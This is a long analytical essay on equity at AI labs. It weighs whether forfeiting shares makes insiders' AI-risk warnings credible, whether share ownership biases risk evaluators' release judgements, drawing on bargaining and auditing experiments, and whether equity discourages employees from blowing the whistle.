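Giving up equity is evidence of what a person believes, but not of whether the belief is true, because someone who is badly wrong about AI would give up as much as someone who is right. Spence similarly noted that a characteristic can be a useful signal for one kind of job and useless for another.

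Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepted that insiders such as Coxon are sincere, but added that "just because they believe it doesn’t mean we should believe them". He thinks nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community built around clear reasoning, and that its members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. If he is right, they would be just as frightened even if the danger were not real, so proof that one of them is sincere should not change a listener's estimate of the danger.

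Sincerity also supports some kinds of claim better than others. An honest engineer who reports that a company skipped a test is probably right, because they were there, but working at a lab gives them only some of the knowledge they would need to predict human extinction by 2030. Marcus (2026) drew roughly this distinction about Coxon in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He thought some of Coxon's statements were true, others were speculative, and some were outside Coxon's expertise. But he valued the resignation post as testimony about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, which Coxon was in a position to describe after three years at the two companies.

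### What weakens the signal

Forfeiting equity is less convincing when its real cost to the person is lower, and that cost depends on how much they have left. Kokotajlo risked roughly $1.7 million, which was most of what his family owned. One of Anthropic's founders, who has about $20 billion, could forfeit the same sum and lose less than 0.01% of their wealth.

Shares in a rival lab can reduce the loss or turn it into a gain, if the warning hurts the company the person left and helps the rival. Coxon's OpenAI shares don't fit this pattern well, since he criticised both companies.

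Fame and a new career somewhat weaken the evidence that giving up equity provides, because they raise what an insincere person can hope to gain. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills interviewed him, and Karpf predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within about a week. But both rewards are easy to overstate. A researcher with three years at top labs could have found a well-paid job without giving a warning, so only the extra pay or status counts as a reward for it. And hardly anyone who resigns gets an audience of that size. A 1 percent chance of fame worth $5 million would be worth $50,000 to an insincere person, much less than even a modest grant of Anthropic shares.

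In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), who develops AI himself, wrote that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but alleged that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined the labs and had timed his exit with the support of effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and they have put a lot of both into AI safety. An organised network could reward someone with approval and work, which would make giving up equity a smaller sacrifice than it looked.

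Yet if Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon is more likely to be sincere, because he held the belief before he had anything to gain by announcing it. The same history would undermine the popular story, in which an ordinary engineer sees something inside a lab and changes his mind. If Coxon was already afraid when he arrived, his leaving afraid is weaker evidence about what is inside the labs than a change of mind would have been.

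Listeners also need to know how much the person gave up, which Coxon has never said. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity. That may be true of the whole grant, but the shares he would have owned two months later were probably worth much less, and they are the better measure of what leaving cost him.

### When is a conditional promise credible?

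A conditional pledge costs a person nothing when they make it. It may never cost them anything, because the condition may never arise or they may break the promise if it does.

Suppose an employee with $2 million of vested shares promises to forfeit them if their lab releases a dangerous model without outside testing, and everyone agrees that there is a 10 percent chance of this. The employee is insincere. Breaking the promise would cause them $100,000 worth of embarrassment, which is far less than the shares are worth, so they plan to keep the shares even if the lab releases such a model. The expected cost of making the promise is 10 percent of $100,000, or $10,000. If credibility is worth $50,000 to them, they will make the promise, and listeners can't tell them from someone who means it.

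If the employee cannot break the promise, the expected cost rises to 10 percent of $2 million, or $200,000. That deters the insincere employee, but not a sincere one who values credibility at $1 million. So a binding promise can be a costly signal as soon as it is made, even if the employee never loses any shares.

The condition has to be reasonably likely, though. At odds of one in a hundred, even a binding promise has an expected cost of only $20,000, so an insincere employee would happily make it. We should therefore expect people who want credit for courage without the expense to choose remote or vague conditions. Sincere employees probably think a disaster is more likely than their colleagues do, so they would expect the same promise to cost them more. If they put the chance at 30 percent, the expected cost is $600,000. Some of the most frightened people may therefore decline to promise.

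If nothing binds them, people will keep a conditional promise only if breaking it would be worse for them than giving up the shares. That can happen when the holding is small, when they care a great deal about their reputation, or when their conscience would trouble them enough. A rising share price makes it less likely. If the $2 million of shares quadruples in value before the condition is met, the person would have to give up $8 million to avoid about the same embarrassment.

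Reputation does more to make promises credible when people make them often. Spence saw costly signals as a substitute for reputation, useful to job seekers because they look for work too rarely to become known as reliable. A researcher who makes one dramatic promise in a career is in the same position. The head of a lab makes public commitments all the time and so should have more to lose by breaking them. Karpf doubts that this restrains anyone, and expects Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to abandon their promises as soon as keeping them becomes inconvenient.

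Altman told Vanity Fair that if OpenAI's share price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). He has no equity in the company, so he can't back this up by forfeiting any, and he gave up very little by saying it. The statement will become informative if he later makes a decision that investors hate.

An escrow would solve much of the problem. A neutral third party holds an asset and hands it over when a stated event occurs. The employee would transfer vested shares to this escrow agent and name in advance someone trusted to judge whether the condition had been met. The pledge would then hold even if the employee had second thoughts or the shares quadrupled in value, and outsiders could find out exactly how much was at stake. This would work only for shares the employee is free to transfer, which normally excludes unvested equity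 and may exclude shares under a lock-up.

A contract could bind the employee without moving the shares, but it would be less reliable. The employee might sell the shares and spend the money before the condition arose. Courts are often unwilling to enforce a promise made in return for nothing, so the other party would have to give something for it. That party must also want to enforce the contract. The lab is a poor choice because, although it would get the forfeited shares back, it would have to argue in public that it had done what its employee feared. Carlsmith's statement about his equity has no such mechanism behind it, so it isn't a credible commitment.

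### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

All of this assumes that a warning is bad for the company, or at least that it might harm the person giving it. Many critics think the opposite, that talk of extinction advertises the product's power and raises the value of the speaker's shares.

Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Marx likewise argued in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that such warnings bring press coverage and impress potential investors.

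This doesn't explain the motives of anyone who has given up the shares, as Coxon had by the time he spoke out.

A better version of the charge doesn't depend on motives. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, allowed that the risks could be real, and argued that a warning could be both alarming and an advertisement, "intentional or not". He joked that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely answer some emails. He was writing about the effect of Coxon's words on the public, which no sacrifice by Coxon could change. But the effect on sales has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

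It is also far from clear that warnings raise valuations. Anthropic listed at about $1.5 trillion with a prospectus that warned of the risk of catastrophe, so the warning evidently didn't scare investors off. But OpenAI delayed its listing amid public fears about AI. Neither case separates the effect of the warnings from everything else that moves a share price. Even Karpf, who thinks the warnings feed another cycle of hype, tells readers they can treat the warnings as one more argument for halting construction of the data centres that the labs badly need.

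Alexander described three theories about the companies' motives. They might be advertising, or distracting people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The theory he hears most is regulatory capture, in which companies persuade the government that the technology is too dangerous for anyone except a few large firms. He thinks all three are plainly false, and he gave three reasons.

He began with experts who have nothing to sell. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10 percent or more. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest, for helping to invent modern AI, now warn about it, Hinton after quitting Google. Yann LeCun, the third winner, runs a $3 billion AI company and says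 he isn't worried. The survey is also evidence against Karpf's explanation, since it's hard to believe that most of those researchers belong to one online community.

Alexander's next reason is that the leaders of the labs said the same things before they had companies to promote. In 2013, when Amodei had no job in technology, he took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. His own company didn't exist yet, so he can't have invented the worry to sell its shares.

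The last reason is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". It would certainly be risky. Firms don't usually tell customers that their product might kill them, and one that does invites strict regulation and boycotts.

These arguments refute the claim that the labs made up the danger, but they are weaker against the suspicion that commercial interest affects how the labs talk about it now. Amodei could have been sincerely afraid since 2013 and still have found, as head of Anthropic, that investors like a certain way of expressing that fear. Evidence about 2013 also can't show how he would choose between safety and Anthropic's share price today.

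The people making the accusation have interests too. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups were amplifying the claim that AI safety is a manipulation campaign because they want AI to stay unregulated. He conceded that well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI and deserve scepticism. If money discredits a speaker, it discredits many people on both sides, and discrediting them doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

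### Greenblatt's puzzle

Even if giving up equity makes a person more believable, there is a reason to let people who judge safety keep theirs. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave this reason in an online discussion about paying risk evaluators in cash. Evaluators who own as much equity as everyone else lose money when they recommend stopping a model, and their colleagues can see this. That makes the recommendation a costly signal, so colleagues learn more from it than they would if the evaluator had no equity.

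Greenblatt added that employees may be more willing to respect an unwelcome decision from a normal colleague than from someone the company pays and treats differently, who can seem to belong to a rival group. He called this the strongest objection he knew of but did not endorse it, and he still concluded that labs should pay evaluators in cash.

Another example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. A lab's evaluators assess 1,000 models, of which 200 are dangerous. Evaluators paid in cash object to 90 percent of the dangerous models and, because they lose no money by objecting, to 20 percent of the safe ones. Evaluators with equity object to 60 percent of the dangerous models and 5 percent of the safe ones.

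| | Paid in cash | Holding equity |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to dangerous models | 180 | 120 |
| Objections to safe models | 160 | 40 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous, given an objection | 53% | 75% |
| Dangerous models that nobody objects to | 20 | 80 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous, given no objection | 3% | 10% |

An objection from someone with equity is more convincing, as Greenblatt's argument implies. But evaluators with equity object less often, and they let through four times as many dangerous models as evaluators without it. Giving evaluators equity therefore helps if managers are ignoring their objections, but makes things worse if the evaluators themselves hesitate to object.

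One person replied to Greenblatt that in a sound process, an evaluator would estimate the risk and the company would then take an action it had chosen beforehand, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seemed or what the finding had cost them. Greenblatt agreed, but he didn't expect labs to have such a process. He also qualified his own objection by noting that if evaluators were so selfless that equity could never corrupt them, losing it would be a weaker signal, because everyone would know they didn't care about money.

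Equity that makes an employee more credible to colleagues may make the same employee less credible to the public. In the discussion of Carlsmith's equity, one participant argued that owning shares helps an employee who is speaking to colleagues, because they can say that the decision is right even though it will hurt them too. Outsiders find it hard to tell what is good for the company, and many believe that talk of extinction helps business. To them a shareholder's warning sounds like salesmanship, so an employee who addresses the public would do better to have no shares.

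The two audiences disagree about how the warning affects the share price. Colleagues know that holding back a major model would probably lower it, so they see a shareholder who argues for this as making a sacrifice. A member of the public who thinks that frightening talk raises the price sees a shareholder making money. They should disagree less about a specific act, such as delaying a product by three months, which is hard to present as clever marketing, than about a general statement that AI may kill everyone, which can be taken as either a sacrifice or marketing.

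Giving up equity removes one reason for outsiders to distrust an employee, but people who dislike the message can find others. Altman owns no shares, and people still call his warnings a sales pitch. After Coxon left with no Anthropic equity, his critics mostly shifted their questions from his money to his politics and friends. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction, complained that people had made false claims about Coxon's career and tried, without real evidence, to portray him as an operative for the Democrats.

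An employee can get some of both benefits by owning shares while arguing inside the company, then forfeiting them before speaking to the public. Kokotajlo did something close to this when he left OpenAI. Someone who refuses equity on joining gives up whatever the grant is worth that day. They will look more impartial from then on, but they will have nothing left to forfeit if they later need to convince their colleagues that the danger has become urgent.

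## Does owning shares bias judgements about safety?

Giving up shares makes an employee look more impartial, but whether they become more impartial depends on how the shares affected their judgement. A risk evaluator with shares might think a new model is too dangerous and approve it anyway, because a delay would cost them money. Or they might read the test results more generously than someone without shares would, and sincerely conclude that the model is safe.

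Punishment deters dishonesty much better than it deters wishful thinking. An evaluator who lies has to worry that private messages will leak or that a colleague will report them. One who believes their own conclusions has no such worry, so a harsher penalty gives them little reason to read the results differently.

### Knowingly choosing the profitable option

There are clear cases of dishonesty in finance. In 2002 New York's attorney general published emails in which analysts at the investment bank Merrill Lynch privately disparaged shares they were recommending to customers. There is no public record of a risk evaluator at an AI lab approving a model they privately thought too dangerous, but it is easy to work out when owning shares would tempt one to do so.

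Owning shares can give an employee a financial reason to delay a release. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cut the share price by 5 percent, while releasing it now would carry a 10 percent chance of an accident that cuts the price by 60 percent. Releasing now would mean an average loss of 6 percent, so a shareholder who cares only about money would choose the delay.

Now suppose the danger is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the model kills everyone, which amounts to 8 million deaths on average. Shares can't lose more than their whole value, so the average loss from releasing is only 0.1 percent. With $5 million of shares, the evaluator would lose $250,000 by delaying and an average of $5,000 by releasing. If they value avoiding their own death at $10 million, close to the figures American regulators use, a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying adds another $10,000 to the loss from releasing,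 but they would still lose more by delaying.

Shares give employees a decent financial reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the company, but almost none to prevent a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm other people. Few people who went into AI safety would knowingly accept a greater risk of catastrophe for money. Bias they don't notice in themselves is probably the bigger danger, because it also affects well-meaning people.

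### Experiments on people given a side

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes an experiment that the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein ran with two colleagues in 1995. Pairs of people read the same 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. One played the motorcyclist, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the driver. Before bargaining over a settlement, each guessed how much a real judge, given the same pages, had awarded. The award was $30,560, and anyone who guessed within $5,000 of it earned a small bonus.

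Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only after they had read it and made their guess. Pairs who knew their sides first failed to settle more often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and got largely the same results. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997), the original researchers attributed the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence, in which people give more weight to evidence for what they want to find. An evaluator at a lab is in the same position as the participants who learned their side first, since they receive their shares before they see each new model's test results.

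A follow-up experiment measured the gap and tested a way to narrow it. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the same case to 98 business students in 49 pairs. On average, the motorcyclists' guesses about the judge's award were $21,783 higher than the drivers', although everyone had an incentive to guess accurately. Among other students, who first had to write down the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was $4,676, too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. Only 4 percent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 percent of the others.

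In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues told participants about the bias, but the warning did not change their guesses or how often they settled. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Training evaluators to watch out for conflicts of interest may therefore achieve very little, and a lab might achieve more by making them write out the best case against release.

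The bias appears within minutes, even with no money at stake. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) studied 391 law students in mock Supreme Court hearings of a real insider-trading case. More than half of the students assigned to argue for the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those assigned to argue against it. Most students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. Some students first read a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but it made no detectable difference to their predictions.

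Bias caused by a role can persist after a person has given up the role and no longer has any reason to favour one side, so Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". If this is right, an evaluator who sells all their shares the day before a review could still be influenced by having owned them for years.

### Auditors and company valuations

Auditors are the closest parallel to a lab's risk evaluators. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest American firms five invented cases each, in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into it. The auditors working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time,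 compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

If the imaginary client made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 27, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because the consent form said the study was about independence and bias, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed over its work for the energy company Enron. The imaginary client still seems to have influenced them, though they had no money at stake and nobody to answer to.

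A second experiment added a cash reward for accuracy. Moore and colleagues put 112 people into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent advising each. After giving public advice, the agents privately estimated the company's value, knowing their clients would never see the estimate. They earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of a figure set by independent experts. The experts' figure was $14 million. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

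The agents probably believed their estimates, since they gave up money by being wrong. They also had little idea how biased they were. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

Surprisingly, how the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Some received a flat $9 and others earned more if their client got a better price, but both groups favoured their own side. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to see through the influence of money than of loyalty, because someone who has exaggerated for money knows why they did it.

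This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that equity is the main source of bias at a lab. The experiment had only 56 agents, split between two sides and three kinds of pay, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also tiny. For an agent whose pay depended on the price, a $5 million change in the price was worth $2.50. We can infer very little from that about how a $1.5 million change in an evaluator's own wealth would affect their judgement.

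### How close is this to a release decision?

Like auditors, risk evaluators review evidence that others have prepared, apply standards that leave room for judgement, and then say yes or no to people who would prefer a yes. But the auditors in the experiment read short invented cases alone, whereas evaluators may spend weeks on a model and argue about it with colleagues. Many evaluators also took the job because they feared what AI might do, and that fear could offset some of the bias or even reverse it.

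The motorcycle case is less like a lab's situation, because a lab's release decision has no opposing side with equal access to the evidence. Bias is probably a bigger problem at a lab as a result. The driver in the experiment had to listen to the motorcyclist, but an evaluator who judges a model too generously may never meet anyone whose job is to disagree.

Experience is unlikely to correct this bias. Lawyers learn what the judge decided, yet Babcock and colleagues thought lawyers would need a great many disappointments before accepting that their own judgement was at fault. Evaluators get much less feedback. If a model has a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster, the person who approved it will appear to have been right 98 times out of 100.

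Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell sincere bias from dishonesty or error. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage securities they created, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Bias, dishonesty or error could each explain those ratings. In auditing, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, attributed a series of American scandals partly to what they called moral seduction, in which professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

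Babcock and Loewenstein found field evidence of self-serving views of fairness in wage negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, where each side could choose which other districts to compare itself with. An AI lab can similarly choose to compare its safety tests with what an ideal developer would do or, more flatteringly, with what its most careless rival does.

No known published study has measured whether equity changes safety judgements at an AI lab. Measuring this would be difficult because labs don't hand out shares at random. Spamann raised the same problem about a study of practising lawyers, who tended to be too optimistic about their own cases but had partly chosen which side to work for. Similarly, people who think AI is manageable may be more willing to join a lab, so employees could be more relaxed about safety than outsiders even if their shares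 had no effect.

Comparing employees with more and less equity could be just as misleading. The largest holdings at Anthropic belong to people who joined early, and most early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. If Marks is right that senior staff are the most concerned, a simple comparison might show that employees with more shares worry more about AI, but that wouldn't mean that owning shares makes people cautious.

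A lab could run a better test cheaply by giving all its evaluators the same results from an unnamed model, then telling half the evaluators that the model was the company's own and the other half that it was a rival's. If the first group rated the results as safer, the lab would know that its evaluators were biased. To find out how much of the bias came from shares, it would also need evaluators who did the same job but owned no shares.

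### What people at the labs say about themselves

The Anthropic employee who pledged half of their equity to charity also argued that owning it hardly affected their judgement. They said they often urged the company to do things that would cost it money, and couldn't remember ever thinking about their own shares while doing so. They added that someone motivated by money would try harder to reduce their tax bill.

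This person acknowledged that their judgement could be biased by their friends, their secure and prestigious job, and the wish to be in the know, but thought the value of their equity added only "a tiny tiny fraction" to these pressures. They guessed that just living in Berkeley or San Francisco affects how a person thinks about AI at least ten times as much as equity does.

A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so never thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no effect. The employee agreed that outsiders had no particular reason to believe them. The experiments support the objection, because the agents who valued the company were poor judges of their own bias. But they also support the employee's ranking, because being on a side had a large effect and the form of pay had no measurable effect.

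Another participant in the discussion wondered whether anyone who could be swayed by shares was right for the job. Someone replied that it will rarely be obvious that human survival depends on a particular decision, or that a particular action would help, and that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the situation is so unclear. This seems right, and it means a lab can't solve the problem just by hiring people of good character.

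Shaya Zarkesh's account is more troubling because Zarkesh recognised the full extent of the bias only after leaving Anthropic. Zarkesh joined in October 2024, rose to lead a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) on 26 November. In the letter, Zarkesh recalls already questioning the company's effect on the world while working there, but not fully appreciating "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until leaving.

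Zarkesh attributes bias more to employees' identity and colleagues than to money. People who think of themselves as altruists find it very painful to consider that their work may be doing harm. Anthropic's case for building powerful AI also depends partly on its competitors being less trustworthy, so an employee who starts to see OpenAI more favourably has to think less of their own job. Biases are also hard to see when intelligent, well-meaning colleagues share them.

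The timing partly supports this explanation. On an ordinary four-year vesting schedule, Zarkesh would have kept nearly half of the original grant after 22 months. If so, leaving changed the people around Zarkesh far more than it changed how much Zarkesh's wealth depended on Anthropic's share price. A large change of mind after leaving suggests that the people mattered more than the shares. But Zarkesh had doubts before leaving, and had hundreds of conversations over the following months with employees of other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, who have biases of their own.

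Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, gives money a larger role. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026), he wrote that a "fear-greed complex" had paralysed him there and has since spread across the San Francisco Bay Area, where there are rumours of enormous funding rounds. He also thinks that people at Anthropic want to be seen as good, above all by themselves and each other, and that the company will generally do whatever increases its power as long as it can still see itself as good. He describes an atmosphere but no specific safety judgement that greed changed, so his essay is better evidence that money tempted people at the lab than that they acted on the temptation.

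### Equity compared with other pressures

This testimony suggests that friends and beliefs bias people at the labs at least as much as shares do. The Anthropic employee concluded that equity was therefore an odd place to intervene. That doesn't follow, because a company can change how it pays an evaluator much more easily than it can change who the evaluator's friends are. One participant in the discussion concluded instead that people at labs should refuse equity and also have a plan for resisting the opinions of those around them.

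The pressures also reinforce each other. An evaluator with no shares would still work with colleagues who nearly all have them. If owning shares makes each of those colleagues slightly more confident that the next model is safe, the evaluator will hear the same optimistic opinion from dozens of people and may mistake it for independent confirmation. Refusing equity therefore removes only part of its effect on the evaluator's own thinking.

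But in a company full of people who are worried about AI, wanting to fit in could make an employee more cautious. Anthropic was once such a company, and former employees told Nolan that it has at times struggled to keep that culture as it grew past 5,000 people. The financial incentive stays the same when the culture changes, because anyone who holds shares loses money when the price falls.

Most employees with large holdings have more at stake in the share price than in their salary. Carlsmith pointed out that even an employee paid entirely in cash might keep quiet to protect their job. Someone earning $400,000 a year who took six months to find another job would lose $200,000. A 30 percent fall in the share price would cost someone with $5 million in shares $1.5 million, nearly four years of that salary. A new employee with almost no equity would have more to lose by being out of work.

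Belief in the company's mission is the hardest of these pressures to separate from equity. Zarkesh describes how people who think their lab is more likely than its rivals to do good can justify compromises that keep it ahead. Those compromises usually support the share price too, so an employee who approves a risky release for the sake of the mission is usually also protecting their own wealth. Even a very honest employee may be unable to tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

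### Whose shares matter most?

How much an employee stands to lose by arguing for caution depends on the size of their holding and on how likely they are to change the decision:

expected loss = value of shares × fall in the price × change in the chance of that fall.

Suppose that holding back a model would cut the share price by 30 percent. If an engineer with $5 million of shares raises the chance of this by 0.1 percentage points by objecting, the engineer's expected loss is $1,500. A risk evaluator with the same holding, whose objection decides whether the model is held back, would lose $1.5 million by objecting.

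| Who objects | Shares held | Effect on the chance of a delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $5 million | 1 in 1,000 | $1,500 |
| One influential member of a review panel | $5 million | 1 in 5 | $300,000 |
| Decisive evaluator | $5 million | certain | $1.5 million |
| Founder with some influence | $20 billion | 1 in 10 | $600 million |

A fall of 30 percent is large but possible. Anthropic's shares lost about 27 percent in their first few days of trading, even though the company had not announced that it was holding back a model. The shares recovered, so a fall is not always a lasting loss. If a delay cut the price by only 5 percent, the decisive evaluator would lose $250,000, which is still a lot of money to most people.

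The engineer's small expected loss does not by itself make the engineer more trustworthy. An objection with a one-in-a-thousand chance of costing them $1.5 million also has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing whatever harm the model would do, so someone who weighed their money against that harm would reach the same answer in either job. But objecting can also mean an unpleasant meeting or an annoyed manager, whether or not it succeeds. Avoiding that is probably worth more than $1,500 to the engineer, so equity has little to do with whether they object. The evaluator stands to lose $1.5 million, which makes the same unpleasantness trivial by comparison.

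The founder's loss of $600 million is by far the largest, but someone with $20 billion would hardly notice it in daily life. Economists often assume that losing a given share of one's wealth hurts about equally at any level of wealth. On that assumption, a 30 percent fall is about as painful for the evaluator as for the founder if nearly all their wealth is in the company. Whose equity matters then depends more on influence over the decision than on the size of the holding. The equity that matters most belongs to the chief executive, the other leaders who can overrule a safety finding, and the few evaluators whose findings those leaders would struggle to ignore.

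People can be biased without doing any of these sums. Spamann's students had nothing to gain, and the agents who received a flat fee favoured their own side anyway, so an engineer with $1,500 at stake may be just as sure as the evaluator that the model is safe. Listing the company may have strengthened this bias. Moore and colleagues argue that immediate and clear incentives influence people more than remote and uncertain ones do. Anthropic's employees can now check the share price on the way into a safety review, while the harm that the review is meant to prevent remains uncertain.

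## Do employees who own shares speak out less?

An employee who judges a model correctly despite owning shares may still keep quiet about its risks. Even an accurate, legal warning to the public, a regulator or a manager can cost them money.

Bad news tends to lower the value of the shares employees own. If the company fires them, they lose the unvested part of their grant. A private company that controls who may sell can stop them from selling the shares they have. A contract can also let the company take shares back from people who speak out, as OpenAI's exit papers did until May 2024.

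Losing the job is often the largest of these costs. The employee in the earlier example is halfway through a $2 million grant whose shares have quadrupled in price, so they own $4 million in shares and have another $4 million still to vest. If they reveal a problem and the price falls by 10 percent, they lose $800,000 on paper. If the company also fires them, they lose the unvested half, by then worth $3.6 million. Even a one-in-four chance of dismissal adds $900,000 to the expected cost. An employee who reports the problem quietly to a manager avoids the fall in the share price but still risks dismissal.

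Equity can also make it easier to speak out. Someone who has sold $4 million of vested shares can hire a lawyer and live for years without a salary. The pressure to stay silent is probably greatest for people who are rich only on paper, as many Anthropic employees are until the lock-up ends.

### What the labs' agreements now allow

In May 2024 OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel vested units and its standard non-disparagement clause. In October it published a policy on raising concerns, which allows staff to report problems internally or to government agencies and forbids retaliation.

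Anthropic had used non-disparagement clauses too. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the clauses against anyone raising safety concerns. That October, Anthropic added a similar promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling dangerous models.

None of this protects unvested equity. Neither company is known to have promised that employees will keep vesting if they are fired after giving a safety warning, and both still expect staff to keep company secrets. OpenAI still controls its tender offers. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that this control gives private labs enormous leverage, for example to make employees sign broad confidentiality agreements. Anthropic will lose most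 of that control when its employees can sell on the stock market.

### Stock options at companies that misreported their accounts

The most direct evidence on equity and whistleblowing comes from accounting scandals. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, studied 663 firms whose shareholders sued them over alleged misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They compared the stock options these firms granted to ordinary employees with grants at a control group.

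During the alleged misreporting, the accused firms granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of their shares, compared with 1.62 percent at the control firms. Fortune (2017) put the difference at 14 percent, presumably after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the firms. It also reported that the accused firms cut their grants by 32 percent once the misreporting stopped.

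The comparison most relevant to silence is the one among the accused firms. Those without a whistleblower had granted options over 2.44 percent of their shares, compared with 1.37 percent at firms with one. False accounts usually make a company look more profitable than it is, which raises the share price, so employees with options gain from the deception and lose when somebody exposes it.

Call and colleagues think the pattern fits managers' incentive to discourage whistleblowing. But it could look much the same even if managers never thought about whistleblowers. Companies tend to give ordinary staff more options when managers believe the shares are overpriced and employees are too optimistic about them, and false accounts make both more likely. Once the false accounts are exposed, options become less attractive and the company has less reason to grant them, which would explain the 32 percent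 drop.

Granting options to employees broadly would also be a wasteful way to buy silence. A finance director who wanted to hide false accounts would do better to reward the few accountants who knew about them than thousands of employees who didn't, although singling out those accountants might look suspicious. Across ordinary companies, the wish to attract and keep staff seems to explain most option plans reasonably well.

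Richard Sloan's *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published response, called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and asked for more research to rule out other explanations. This is a fair criticism of both the 78 percent figure and the claim about motives. Firms that give options to everybody may differ from other firms in age, size or staff loyalty, and any of these could affect whether someone speaks out. Shivaram Rajgopal, one of the three researchers, has also stressed company culture. In Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016), he said employees at Wells Fargo, where 5,300 people were involved in a scandal, stayed silent because they feared losing their jobs.

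In theory, shares could encourage people to speak up, because a long-term shareholder should want a fraud stopped before it grows. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out this argument, then cites research that points the other way. An AI researcher who expects to own shares for ten years has a similar reason to want a dangerous fault repaired, but the shares also give them a reason to prefer that it be repaired quietly.

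At an AI lab, the effect of granting equity matters more than the motive, because owning shares could make employees less likely to speak out even if nobody at the lab intended that.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

Employees do expose misconduct, and most of those who give their names suffer serious consequences. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, removed smaller firms and weak cases, and searched about 800 news articles per case to find who first brought the alleged fraud to light.

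Employees exposed the fraud in 17 percent of cases. The media and industry regulators each accounted for 13 percent, auditors for 10 percent, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, for 7 percent. Shareholders exposed only 3 percent, though they had plenty of money at stake. Employees learn about a fraud through their normal work, whereas outside investors have to look for it.

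Dyck and colleagues examined 27 of the employee cases closely. Ten of the whistleblowers stayed anonymous. Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. Many said they wouldn't blow the whistle again.

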